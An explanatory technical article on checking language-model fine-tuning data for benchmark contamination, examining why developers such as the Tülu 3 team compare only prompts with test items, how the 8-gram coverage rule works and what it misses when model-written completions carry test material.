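# Checking training data for benchmark overlap when the answers were written by language models: why only prompts are compared, and what that misses

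## What is being checked, and who wrote the answers?

Benchmark decontamination is the practice of searching a language model's training data for questions from the tests that will later measure the model, and removing any that turn up. Developers do this because a model trained on the test questions can score well on them without being good at the task. In much of the data they search, the questions now come from people or models, and other language models write the answers. For such data, many developers compare only the questions with the test. The best-known statement of this practice is in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

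### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a rule for marking the responses. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes two well-known ones: MMLU, with thousands of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval, whose short programming problems come with unit tests that a correct program has to pass. Other benchmarks consist of arithmetic word problems. Marking is easy there, because each item has a reference answer (the answer that the benchmark counts as correct) and a program can compare it with the last number in the model's response. Here is an invented item of that sort:

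> A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 95 rolls before noon and gives 9 to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left to sell?

The reference answer is 64: the trays hold 168 rolls, and 95 and then 9 come off.

The baker problem is in the benchmark as a sample of the many similar problems that users might bring. If a model solves the benchmark items, concluding that it can solve similar problems requires assuming that a high score reliably indicates genuine generalization. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes this as a strong assumption.

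Contamination undermines that assumption. Training data is contaminated when it contains test content, or material derived from it, that can raise a benchmark score without a matching gain in ability. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and a model can solve 60% of problems of this type. If 200 of the items were in its training data and it memorised all their answers, it gets those 200 right and 60% of the other 800, or 480, so it scores 68%. A rival that can solve 65% of such problems, but has seen none of the items, scores 65% and ranks lower.

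The inflation is probably greater on a benchmark's easy items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. If so, the items that still measure something are mostly the hard ones. Overlap can also mislead developers, who choose between training sets by training a model on each and comparing scores. A training set that contains evaluation questions looks more useful than it is, which *OpenThoughts* (2025) gives as its reason for decontaminating.

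None of this requires anyone to cheat. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, point out that the designer of an evaluation used to specify both the training set and the test set, and could keep them apart. Now model developers assemble their own training data, often without releasing it, and other people write the tests and often publish them. Zhang and colleagues list three ways for the two to meet:

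- Web scrapers collect the published test from a public repository.
- The test draws on material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles, and the training data includes the same material.
- Someone evaluates a model through its developer's paid interface, and the developer stores the questions and trains a later model on them.

Copies make these problems worse. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new benchmarks soon spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. Some developers also deliberately include benchmark data in training to climb a leaderboard.

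Researchers define contamination differently. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines it as any leak of information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. This includes altered copies of test items, such as paraphrases, items with text removed or added, and items whose official answer has been replaced by a model-generated one. The definition excludes general practice at the task, so a model that trains on other arithmetic problems is learning arithmetic, and its score is still fair. It also generally excludes test questions that appear without answers, though Palavalli and colleagues concede that these will probably improve performance and that some earlier work does call them contamination. That last disagreement matters little for the data discussed here, because the questions almost always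 appear with answers.

### Prompts and completions

The data comes from a stage called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. A language model first trains on a huge body of general text, mostly from the web. After this, it can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. SFT teaches it to answer by training it to reproduce example answers to requests.

Each training example therefore has two parts. The prompt is the request, and the completion is the answer the model is trained to produce. If the prompt is the baker problem, the completion might be "14 trays of 12 rolls make 168 rolls. After selling 95 she has 73, and after giving away 9 she has 64."

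The two halves play unequal parts in training. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the completion. SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the completion, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The sum runs over the completion only, so the prompt supplies context but the model is not trained to predict it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this prompt masking and says that the completions are what the model actually learns from. A prompt-only check searches for benchmark overlap in the prompts and ignores the completions, so it covers only the part of each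 example that the model usually does not learn to produce.

Many examples are longer than one question and one answer. A conversation alternates between user turns and model turns, sometimes after a system message with standing instructions. The prompt in such an example is all the user turns together. Lambert describes two common ways to train on a conversation. The sum above can include every model turn, or only the last one, with everything before it treated as context. Either way, a check that covers only user turns misses the earlier model turns.

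### Where the completions come from

People once wrote most completions. According to Lambert, human-written datasets of about 10,000 examples were the state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared. Large synthetic datasets have since overtaken them on most tasks. The model that writes the completions is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. A dataset can have several teachers, and the student receives only their text.

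Some datasets already include the teacher's answers. WildChat, for instance, is a large collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Lambert and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from the part where GPT-4 had responded. They generally kept an existing response if a human or a frontier model had written it, after filtering out empty responses and those containing information about models or their developers.

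Where the existing answer came from a weaker model, or where there was none, they had GPT-4o write a new one. This is a regenerated completion, meaning one that a language model writes to replace the original answer or fill a gap. Sometimes only part of the answer is missing. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a later model family from the same institute, used a public set of maths problems with worked reasoning, some of which broke off before reaching a solution. *Olmo 3* reran the prompts for those incomplete answers through QwQ-32B, the model that had written the originals, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, and discarded any answers that were still incomplete.

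A model may have written the prompt as well as the answer. To get more mathematics and coding training examples, Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary people, such as "a machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", and asked it to write a problem suited to each. GPT-4o then solved the mathematics problems, about 220,000 in all, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs for the 35,000 coding problems.

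Teachers make mistakes, so developers often sample several completions to the same prompt and keep only the good ones. If the prompt has a known answer, they keep the completions that reach it. Suppose a developer finds the baker problem in a collection of exercises that lists the answer as 64, and samples 16 completions. Eleven end in 64. Four leave out the neighbour and end in 73, and one has a multiplication error. The developer drops those five and trains on the other eleven, which each word the solution differently. The collection, rather than the teacher, determined which final answer was kept.

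Code responses are checked similarly, but with tests instead of a number. For one of its coding sets, the *Olmo 3* team sampled up to 16 responses per prompt from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1. When there is nothing to check responses against, a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer can score them. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt.

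Sampling several answers to a prompt also repeats the prompt in the training data. *Olmo 3* reused a maths collection that contained each prompt 16 times, with different completions, and kept the repetition. A test question that got into such a collection would appear in training 16 times.

### Four ways for the test to get in

The standard way to search a large body of text for a test question is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Counting in words, the first 8-gram of the baker problem is "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls", the second starts at "baker", and the problem's 30 words contain 23 in all. In a simple version of the method, which *OpenThoughts* uses as one of two criteria, a training sample counts as contaminated if it shares at least one 13-gram with an evaluation sample.

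Whether such a search finds anything depends on where the test material sits, and in what form. There are four possibilities.

1. **The copied question.** The prompt contains the baker problem word for word, perhaps after an instruction to reason step by step. The completion may be entirely new, but the student still trains on a test question.

2. **The reworded question.** The prompt reads: "From 14 trays holding a dozen rolls apiece, a bakery sold 95 by midday, and a neighbour got 9 for free. What number remained?" The calculation and the answer are those of the test item, yet the two texts do not share even three consecutive words.

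3. **Test material in the answer.** The prompt asks for three word problems, with solutions, for a class of ten-year-olds. The teacher obliges, and the second of its three is the baker problem with 64 worked out underneath.

4. **The contaminated teacher.** The teacher trained on the benchmark, and the developer then has it solve problems about trains and fences. Nothing from the baker problem appears in any prompt or any completion, but the student learns to reproduce the work of a model that may owe some of its skill on this benchmark to having seen it.

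Comparing prompts can find the copied question, and n-grams are enough to do it. It can also find the reworded question in principle, but only by comparing meaning, because the two texts share almost no wording. No comparison of prompts can find test material that appears only in the answer, as when the prompt asks for three word problems and the completion includes the one about the baker. Searching the completions could find that problem, but it would not reveal the contaminated teacher, which leaves no test text in either the prompt or the completion.

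## How does a prompt-only check work, and who uses one?

A developer running a prompt-only check has to decide how much wording a prompt must share with a test question to count as a copy, and how many copies make a dataset contaminated. Lambert and colleagues published both of their thresholds and the scripts that apply them. They used the check to compare public datasets they were considering for Tülu 3 with every benchmark in their evaluation suite.

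### The matching rule

The search covers only the user turns. Lambert and colleagues left out the completions because language models have often regenerated them in open datasets. The rule then works up from single tokens to whole datasets:

1. A token in a test item matches a training example if it lies in an 8-gram that both texts contain.
2. A test item overlaps with a training example if more than 50% of its tokens match that same example.
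3. A dataset is contaminated if its examples overlap with more than 2% of the items in any one evaluation.

The share in the second step is called coverage. For a test item $q$ and a training prompt $d$,

$$\text{coverage}(q, d) = \frac{\text{tokens of } q \text{ that lie in an 8-gram shared with } d}{\text{all tokens of } q}$$

and $q$ overlaps with the dataset if its coverage by some single prompt is above 0.5.

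Because the denominator is the length of the test item, other text in the prompt makes no difference. The baker problem has full coverage even if it sits at the end of a 500-word prompt. All the matches must come from one example so that stock phrases in different prompts don't add up. "How many rolls does she have left to sell" is nine words long and could easily occur in an unrelated exercise. If matches from different prompts counted together, a large enough dataset would cover many questions that nobody had copied into it.

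The software adds some practical limits. Local Research Group, a study group that followed the same procedure for its own data, reproduces the scripts' documentation in a public notebook. The scripts index each user turn as a separate document, so if a user typed half of a problem in one message and half in the next, neither message would cover more than 50% of it. Each search also returns at most 100 hits by default. The developers advise raising this limit, for example to 10,000, before cleaning a dataset. They add that the search may still miss some matches, and that users can run it again on the cleaned data to check the result.

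### How much change the rule tolerates

Suppose a training prompt contains the 30-word baker problem with a few words changed. Each change breaks the problem into shorter unchanged runs, and only runs of eight words or more count towards coverage. The numbers 14, 12, 95 and 9 are words 4, 7, 12 and 18 of the problem, and "rolls" appears as words 8, 13 and 24.

| Change in the training prompt | Unchanged runs (words) | Coverage | Overlap? |
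|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30/30 | Yes |
| 95 becomes 85 | 11, 18 | 29/30 | Yes |
| All four numbers change | 3, 2, 4, 5, 12 | 12/30 | No |
| "Rolls" becomes "buns" throughout | 7, 4, 10, 6 | 10/30 | No |
| Words 8, 16 and 24 change | 7, 7, 7, 6 | 0/30 | No |

Changing 95 to 85 reduces coverage by only one word. So does changing any other single word from the ninth to the twenty-second, such as "noon" at word 15, because at least eight unchanged words remain on each side.

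Changing words 8, 16 and 24 leaves no run of eight unchanged words, so coverage falls to zero. Using "buns" for the first and last "rolls", and "then" for "and", makes these three changes, and the answer is still 64. Changing only words 8 and 16 is also enough to escape the rule, because only the last 14 words still count and 14/30 is below the threshold.

A person can defeat the check this way without knowing about it. Someone adapting the problem for a different class might replace only "rolls" with "buns", and the prompt would pass.

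Longer items are harder to disguise with the same number of changes. Changing one word can remove at most eight words from coverage, the changed word and up to seven neighbours. A 100-word problem with four new numbers therefore keeps at least 68% coverage, while the baker problem drops to 40%. A question with seven tokens or fewer contains no 8-gram, so this rule cannot match it even to an exact copy.

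### Why n-grams rather than embeddings

The scripts can also compare meaning instead of wording, using an embedding model that converts each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Lambert and colleagues nevertheless chose n-grams, because they found it hard to tell real paraphrases from texts that were merely of the same kind. For example, a training prompt might describe a baker who fills 9 trays with 20 rolls each and drops one tray. It resembles the test item in subject, vocabulary and style, but it is a different problem. A similarity threshold low enough to catch every rewording of the test item might also remove this prompt and many like it. A school mathematics dataset could lose a good deal of legitimate training material this way.

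They also found that partial n-gram overlap caught trivially altered test items, such as mathematics problems in which only the numbers differed. As the baker problem shows, the method works better for long problems than for short ones with several numbers.

### What Lambert and colleagues removed

Lambert and colleagues handled a dataset that counted as contaminated differently depending on which evaluations it overlapped with. They had divided their benchmarks into two suites. They used the development suite to guide their choice of data and training settings. It includes MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K (school word problems much like the baker problem) and MATH (competition mathematics). The unseen suite includes GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AGIEval (questions based on human entrance and qualification exams). They did not look at scores on this suite while developing the models,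 so that they could later use it to check whether they had tuned their choices too closely to the development benchmarks.

If a dataset was contaminated with an unseen evaluation, they dropped the whole dataset. If it was contaminated only with development evaluations, they dropped it if doing so didn't significantly hurt the model's performance. Otherwise they kept the dataset and removed the individual examples that matched a test item.

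A weakness of the second rule is that a dataset may seem too valuable to drop partly because it is contaminated. The damage is limited, since the matching examples are removed either way. But when a dataset known to contain test questions is kept, any altered test questions that the n-grams missed stay in training.

Lambert and colleagues kept cleaned versions of five datasets for which they list substantial overlap:

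| Dataset | Share of benchmark items that overlapped | Share of the dataset removed |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca (coding) | HumanEval 70.7% | 3.5% |
| NuminaMath-TIR (mathematics) | MATH 18.2% | 11.3% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 part (user chats) | Do-Anything-Now 54.0%, JailbreakTrigger 9.0% | 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | Do-Anything-Now 39.7%, JailbreakTrigger 19.0% | 1.1% |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | WildGuardTest 8.2%, HarmBench 6.3% | 0.7% |

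The share of training data removed can be very different from the share of the benchmark it overlapped with. The prompts removed from Evol CodeAlpaca made up 3.5% of the dataset but overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval, or 116 of its 164 problems. The cleaned dataset has 107,276 prompts, which implies that about 3,900 were removed, or more than 30 for each affected problem. A developer who reports only the share of training data removed leaves out the more important number, which is the share of the test that overlapped.

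Lambert and colleagues left four other datasets with large overlaps out of the training data entirely. Among them, Daring-Anteater overlapped with 30.7% of MATH, and OpenAssistant 2 with 18.3% of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users posted online, overlapped with about 19% of both AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. The researchers had a separate reason to exclude ShareGPT, because its users had not agreed to its release or its use in training.

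LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations with chatbots, was the worst case. It overlapped substantially with ten benchmarks, including MMLU (10.3% of the benchmark), HumanEval (17.7%) and Do-Anything-Now (90.3%). It also overlapped with 18.7% of AGIEval's English questions, and was the only dataset on the list to overlap substantially with an unseen evaluation.

Lambert and colleagues concluded from these results that records of real chatbot use are likely to contain benchmark items, and that developers should clean those records before training. Some of the overlap probably comes from people pasting test questions into chatbots to see how well they answer. Do-Anything-Now, by contrast, collects prompts that users were already sharing to get chatbots to ignore their safety rules, so the benchmark and the chat logs drew on the same material.

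Their list includes only overlaps above 5%, although the threshold for contamination is 2%. The rule requires no action below 2%, so a dataset can overlap with three HumanEval problems (1.8%) and be left unchanged, but a fourth would put it over the threshold. The threshold applies to each dataset separately, so several datasets in a training mixture could each contribute three different problems.

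### The effect on scores

Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on successive versions of their data mixture. They produced the fourth and fifth intermediate versions through several rounds of decontamination, which they report caused small drops in performance.

A drop could mean that the test questions had been inflating the scores. It could also come from losing useful examples, since a prompt that contains a HumanEval problem also teaches some programming. Separating the two explanations would take a control, such as removing the same number of similar examples that do not match the test. Chance is less of a concern, at least for a model of this size. When Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model with five different random seeds, its average score ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. For the 70B model, three seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6, a range wide enough to hide a small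 effect of decontamination.

### Prompt-only checks in 2026

Developers still check only prompts, though their matching methods differ. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines n-grams, embeddings and a judge model, but applies them only to user turns and prompts.

*Tmax* (2026), which covers models that carry out tasks through a computer's command line, uses a simpler rule. It compares task descriptions in the training data with those in two benchmarks, and flags a training task if it shares a single run of 13 tokens with a benchmark task. This would catch the baker problem with 95 changed, because 18 consecutive words stay the same. It would miss the version with four new numbers, where the longest shared run is 12 words. No task in the Tmax dataset overlapped with either benchmark. Only one of the other datasets compared had any measurable overlap, at 0.5% of its tasks for one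 benchmark and 0.2% for the other.

A developer who finds overlap after training can also remove the overlapping questions from the test instead of from the training data. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a paper on a speech model, used this approach. The developers looked for evaluation prompts that appeared whole inside a training prompt, found many in two sets of spoken questions, Llama Questions and SD-QA, and recalculated the scores without them. This avoids training the model again, but the new scores come from a smaller test, and only exact matches have been removed.

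Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, used benchmarks that consist largely of writing and instruction-following requests. Two such requests can share a lot of conventional phrasing without being the same task, so the team removed a training prompt only if it was identical to a test prompt after minor normalisation, or if it passed an n-gram overlap threshold and also shared something specific with the test prompt, such as a quoted title, a named entity or a long reference text.

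They compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks and removed 27 (0.2%). All 27 came from one writing dataset; 12 matched WritingBench and 15 matched Creative Writing v3. As with Evol CodeAlpaca, the percentage does not show how many test items were affected.

Ignoring the completions was easy to justify in this project because Weng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses during training and learns from the scores they receive. They took only the prompts from their source datasets and discarded the original responses, so, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, there were no ready-made completions that could contain test material.

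Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) faced this situation in *CHIMERA*, where they built a dataset of 9,225 difficult problems, mostly in mathematics and science. GPT-5 wrote each problem with a short answer, and a large Qwen3 model wrote a detailed solution. They then used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model on the data. Its scores rose on most of the seven benchmarks they used.

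To see whether contamination could explain the gains, they compared the problems with two of these benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a selection from GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. Their measure was the average, over all training questions, of the highest similarity to any test question:

$$\text{Score}_n = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} \frac{|G_n(t) \cap G_n(s)|}{|G_n(t) \cup G_n(s)|}$$

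Here $T$ is the set of training questions, $S$ the set of test questions, and $G_n$ the set of distinct n-grams in a question. The fraction is 1 if two questions have exactly the same n-grams and 0 if they have none in common.

The score for GPQA-Diamond was 0 with both 8-grams and 13-grams. The score for HLE was 0 with 13-grams and 0.00000789 with 8-grams. Zhu and colleagues infer that the gains are unlikely to come from contamination.

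Copies can go unnoticed in an average like this when the dataset is large. Ten exact copies among a million training questions would add only 0.00001 to the score. CHIMERA is small enough for the result to be informative, because one exact copy among its 9,225 questions would produce a score of at least 0.000108, about fourteen times the figure for HLE. The 13-gram score of zero is stronger evidence, because it means that no training question shares a run of 13 words with any question in either benchmark. The tiny 8-gram score for HLE must therefore come from a few shared phrases of eight to twelve words. The check establishes that GPT-5 did not copy questions from these two benchmarks into its problems word for word.

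A score of zero does not show that the problems are new. The reworded version of the baker problem would also score zero, and a model that has seen a test question can reproduce it in different words.

The comparison also left out the other five benchmarks, which are all sets of problems from two American mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The model's three largest gains were among these five: 9.7 points on HMMT November 2025, 6.5 on HMMT February 2025 and 5.3 on AIME 2024. It gained 4.3 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.7 on HLE.

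For the largest of these gains, the models' dates are better evidence about whether the test leaked than the n-grams are. The versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3 that wrote the data date from July and August 2025, as does the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained, so none of them can have seen the problems of a competition held that November. A leak is therefore not a plausible cause of the gain, although the size of the gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 18.9 points). The same argument does not work for AIME 2024, whose problems had been public for more than a year by then.

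Zhu and colleagues checked less than 2% of the text that the model trained on. They compared the questions, which average 211 words, with the benchmarks, but not the solutions, which average 11,121 words.

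## Why are the answers left out, and does the reasoning hold?

Lambert and colleagues compared only the prompts because "completions in training datasets are often regenerated using language models". They do not explain why regeneration makes the completions not worth searching. The missing steps are easy to fill in, and most are sound, but they support a narrower conclusion than leaving the completions out altogether.

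### A reconstruction of the argument

Suppose a public dataset contains the baker problem together with the benchmark's own worked solution. A developer keeps the prompt and has a language model write a new completion. The new solution will probably arrive at 64, but it may not share any 8-grams with the old one. In that case, searching the completions for the benchmark's solution would find nothing, even though the student would be training on a test question with the right answer. Searching the prompts would still find the copy, because the prompt has not changed.

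Many benchmarks offer even less to search for, because the reference answer is a single number or letter. "64" contains no 8-gram, and a rule that accepted shorter matches would flag every completion with the number 64 in it. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for very large text collections and used it to look for 24 benchmarks in web data. For question-answering benchmarks they, too, searched for the questions rather than the answers, because a question is usually long enough to identify the item, whereas an answer may be only an option or a number.

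Checking prompts also suits the order of the work. Lambert and colleagues cleaned the prompts while collecting them, and gathered or generated the completions afterwards. They then reused some of the prompts for preference tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. All 9,500 prompts from No Robots, a dataset written by expert workers, went into both stages. Checking the prompts once covers every completion that a model later writes for them, which avoids a new check for each batch of completions.

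The length of completions is a weak reason to leave them out. Longer text takes more time to search, but the added time is small. Xu and colleagues indexed 8.7 gigabytes of text in 324 seconds. The supervised fine-tuning data for Tülu 3 has 939,344 examples, and training used at most 4,096 tokens of each, which comes to about 15 gigabytes if every example is full length and a token takes four bytes. At the same speed, indexing all of it would take about ten minutes. Long completions also contain more stock phrases that could match by accident, but the coverage threshold in the Tülu 3 rule already prevents most accidental matches.

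### What the argument leaves open

"Answer" here can mean the benchmark's reference answer, such as 64, or the completion in the training example, which may run to thousands of words. Developers have good reason not to search for reference answers, because they are short. But they could still search the completions for the test questions, which are just as long and distinctive there as in a prompt.

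The argument therefore holds for examples whose prompts already match a test question. The developer will remove these examples anyway, so comparing their completions with the reference answers adds almost nothing. But when a prompt matches nothing, the argument gives no reason to assume that the completion is clean. If the prompt asks for three word problems and the teacher includes the baker problem, the completion contains a test question even though a model wrote it.

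The stated reason also does not apply to all of the Tülu 3 data, since Lambert and colleagues kept many existing responses. Three sources of human-written material, FLAN v2, No Robots and OpenAssistant, supplied 106,614 of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, about 11% of the total. Their answers did not need to be regenerated, so the original wording may still be in the data, where an overlap check could find it.

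This matters most when someone has altered the question but not the answer. For example, a teacher might rewrite the description of a programming exercise for a class and copy the benchmark's sample program underneath. The prompt would pass an n-gram check, but comparing the completion with the benchmark's program would catch the overlap, provided that no model had rewritten the program in the meantime. Xu and colleagues report that a large majority of the contaminated questions they found appeared with the correct answer. The case for ignoring completions is therefore weakest for the human-written part of a dataset, where a search for long reference answers has a real chance of finding matches.

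### What a regenerated answer still teaches

Regenerating an answer changes its wording, but the wording doesn't affect the score on a benchmark that grades only the final answer. A student model that has memorised "so she has 64 rolls left" gets the question right whether the sentence came from the benchmark or from GPT-4o.

How much this inflates the score depends on how often the teacher is right. Let $f$ be the share of benchmark items that are in the training data, $a$ the share of those items whose completion ends in the reference answer, and $s$ the share of items that the student can solve without help. If the student memorises every completion, and the leaked items are no easier or harder than the rest, then

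$$\text{inflation} = \big[(1-f)\,s + f\,a\big] - s = f\,(a - s)$$

Take the earlier benchmark of 1,000 items, with 200 of them in the training data and a student that can solve 60% unaided:

| Completions for the 200 leaked items | Student's score | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 68% | 8 |
| From a teacher that is right 90% of the time | 66% | 6 |
| From the same teacher, filtered against the reference answers | 67.2–68% | 7.2–8 |
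| From a teacher that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 0 |
| From a teacher that is right 40% of the time | 56% | −4 |

A teacher that is right 90% of the time answers 180 of the 200 items correctly and 20 wrongly, so replacing the reference answers with its completions removes only a quarter of the inflation. Filtering out the wrong completions restores most of that quarter. In the best case, the teacher solves every item in at least one attempt, and the student scores 68%. In the worst case, the teacher fails on the same 20 items every time, so those items drop out of the training data. The student still solves 12 of them unaided and scores 67.2%.

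These are upper limits, since a student that memorises only half of the completions gains about half as much. The formula still shows that regeneration would make a leaked question harmless if the teacher were no better at the test than the student, but developers normally choose a teacher because it is better.

### Seeing the question, the answer or both

The formula assumes that a question and its answer inflate scores only when the model trains on both. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested this directly for machine translation in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*. In translation, the question is a sentence in one language (the source) and the answer is its translation (the target). They searched the training data for the test sentences, dropped any matches from the test, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They then resumed training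 from intermediate versions of each model with test material mixed in. Some runs included only the sources, some only the targets, and some the full pairs in the same format as the test. They also varied how many copies the model saw (1, 10 or 100) and when it saw them.

Full pairs consistently raised the scores, by up to about 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. BLEU measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sources alone or targets alone had small effects that varied by language pair, and extra copies did not increase them.

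Training on high-quality translations might also have made the models better translators in general, so Kocyigit and colleagues ran the same models on the following year's test, which none of them had seen. The average improvement was up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on the new one when the models had trained on full pairs, but the difference was negligible when they had trained on only one side of the pairs.

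The study gives some support to the prompt-only check. A completion that contains only reference answers, without their questions, probably does little harm, at least in this setting. Questions alone also did little harm, but in fine-tuning data they come with answers. A completion that contains three word problems with their solutions has the harmful combination of questions and answers, and a prompt-only check doesn't examine completions.

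The two halves can inflate scores without being next to each other. In one comparison, Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the sources and targets as separate texts, with no indication of which belonged together. This inflated scores more than inserting targets alone, but less than inserting full pairs. The effect was stronger when a source and its target fell in the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update.

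It is hard to say how large the effects would be in fine-tuning. Kocyigit and colleagues used the benchmark's own translations, and BLEU scores depend on matching the reference's wording, so a teacher model's different but equally good translations would have raised scores less. However, much of the effect faded with further training, and it may fade less after supervised fine-tuning, which comes late in training. For German to English, 100 copies inserted early in training raised the larger model's score by about 70 points at first and by about 40 after another 100,000 steps. The study also used only one starting point and one data order for each model size.

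### TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a widely used dataset for preference tuning, contains test questions with model-written answers. Its 63,967 prompts come from six public sources. To cover truthfulness, they include every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. For each prompt, four models picked at random from a pool of 17 wrote completions, and GPT-4 scored them.

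All 255,864 completions were therefore new, and a search of them for TruthfulQA's reference answers might well have found little, even though the prompts were the test questions. The reference answers may also have influenced the scores, because Cui and colleagues remark that such answers make it easier for the annotator to judge a completion. If GPT-4 had the reference answers when it scored the completions, they helped decide which completions counted as better, much as they do when a developer filters completions by their final answer.

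Cui and colleagues checked for contamination only from AlpacaEval and the test sets of two of their sources. They removed 48 matches and advised users to check the data against their own benchmarks. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, their report on Tülu 2, they left TruthfulQA scores out of comparisons with any model trained on UltraFeedback. Hugging Face's collection *preference datasets for dpo* includes a version of UltraFeedback without those prompts.

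Leaving the scores out was prudent, but the prompts may not have inflated them much. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and on parts of it, and measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA:

| Preference data | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6 |
| Only the 811 TruthfulQA prompts | 55.7 |
| Only the FLAN prompts | 62.4 |
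| All of UltraFeedback | 69.3 |

Training on the test questions alone did not raise the score, while training on unrelated prompts from FLAN raised it by almost six points. But a run on 811 prompts involves far less training than a run on about 61,000, so the test questions might still have helped raise the score as part of the full set. Testing this would require training on UltraFeedback with only the TruthfulQA prompts removed.

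The results for Tülu 3 come fairly close to that comparison. Lambert and colleagues used a decontaminated part of UltraFeedback, along with other data, for preference tuning. *SmolTulu* (2024), a paper on a small model that reused the 8B version of this preference data, reports a second check, which found an overlap with only 0.61% of TruthfulQA. Yet preference tuning raised the TruthfulQA score of the 8B Tülu 3 model from 46.8 to 56.1, and of the 70B model from 55.7 to 67.9. The models and data differ from those in the 2024 experiment, but gains of roughly the same size evidently do not require having the test questions in the training data.

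This is less reassuring about supervised fine-tuning, where memorisation is probably more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the completion itself, whereas preference tuning increases the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The updates in preference tuning are often smaller too. Ivison and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 for preference tuning of Tülu 2, a tenth of the rate Lambert and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning of the 8B Tülu 3 model.

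In another preference dataset, overlap with the test seems to have lowered the score. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes reward models trained partly on synthetic preference data, some of whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. When the developers removed all pairs with overlapping prompts and retrained with the same settings, the scores went up. They suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's preferences. This would match the bottom row of the earlier table, where the completions for the leaked items are wrong more often than the student would have been.

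### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval prompts in chat logs

The most recent counter-evidence comes from a supervised fine-tuning dataset. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 250,333 English prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat collection with the worst overlap in the Tülu 3 survey, and had open models write new completions. Their method, CoDIT, compares the teacher model before and after it learned to follow instructions. At each step, it limits the choice to tokens that are plausible under the later version and picks the one whose probability rose most between the two versions.

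The prompts overlapped heavily with two of the three benchmarks. They included exact copies of 32.5% of the items in MT-Bench (26 of 80) and 23.7% of those in AlpacaEval 2.0 (191 of 805), but only 0.2% of those in WildBench (2 of 1,024). Including near-copies, identified by shared runs of characters, raised these figures to 51%, 39% and 2%.

Ichinose and colleagues then removed every prompt that was at least 80% similar to a test prompt by the character measure, trained Llama 3.1 8B again on 80,000 examples, and did the same for several rival datasets. Four of the results, with scores before and after filtering:

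| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | WildBench score |
|---|---|---|
| CoDIT, Gemma 3 as teacher | 72.9 → 69.6 | 54.1 → 52.1 |
| CoDIT, Qwen3-8B as teacher | 55.3 → 53.5 | 48.3 → 46.8 |
| LMSYS prompts, ordinary Gemma 2 completions | 31.9 → 30.1 | 36.2 → 33.8 |
| WebR-Pro (prompts and answers rewritten from web text) | 34.5 → 35.9 | 37.2 → 39.4 |

CoDIT kept a large lead, so the overlap does not explain its advantage. Part of that lead could not have come from the overlap, because the ordinary Gemma 2 completions also answer prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

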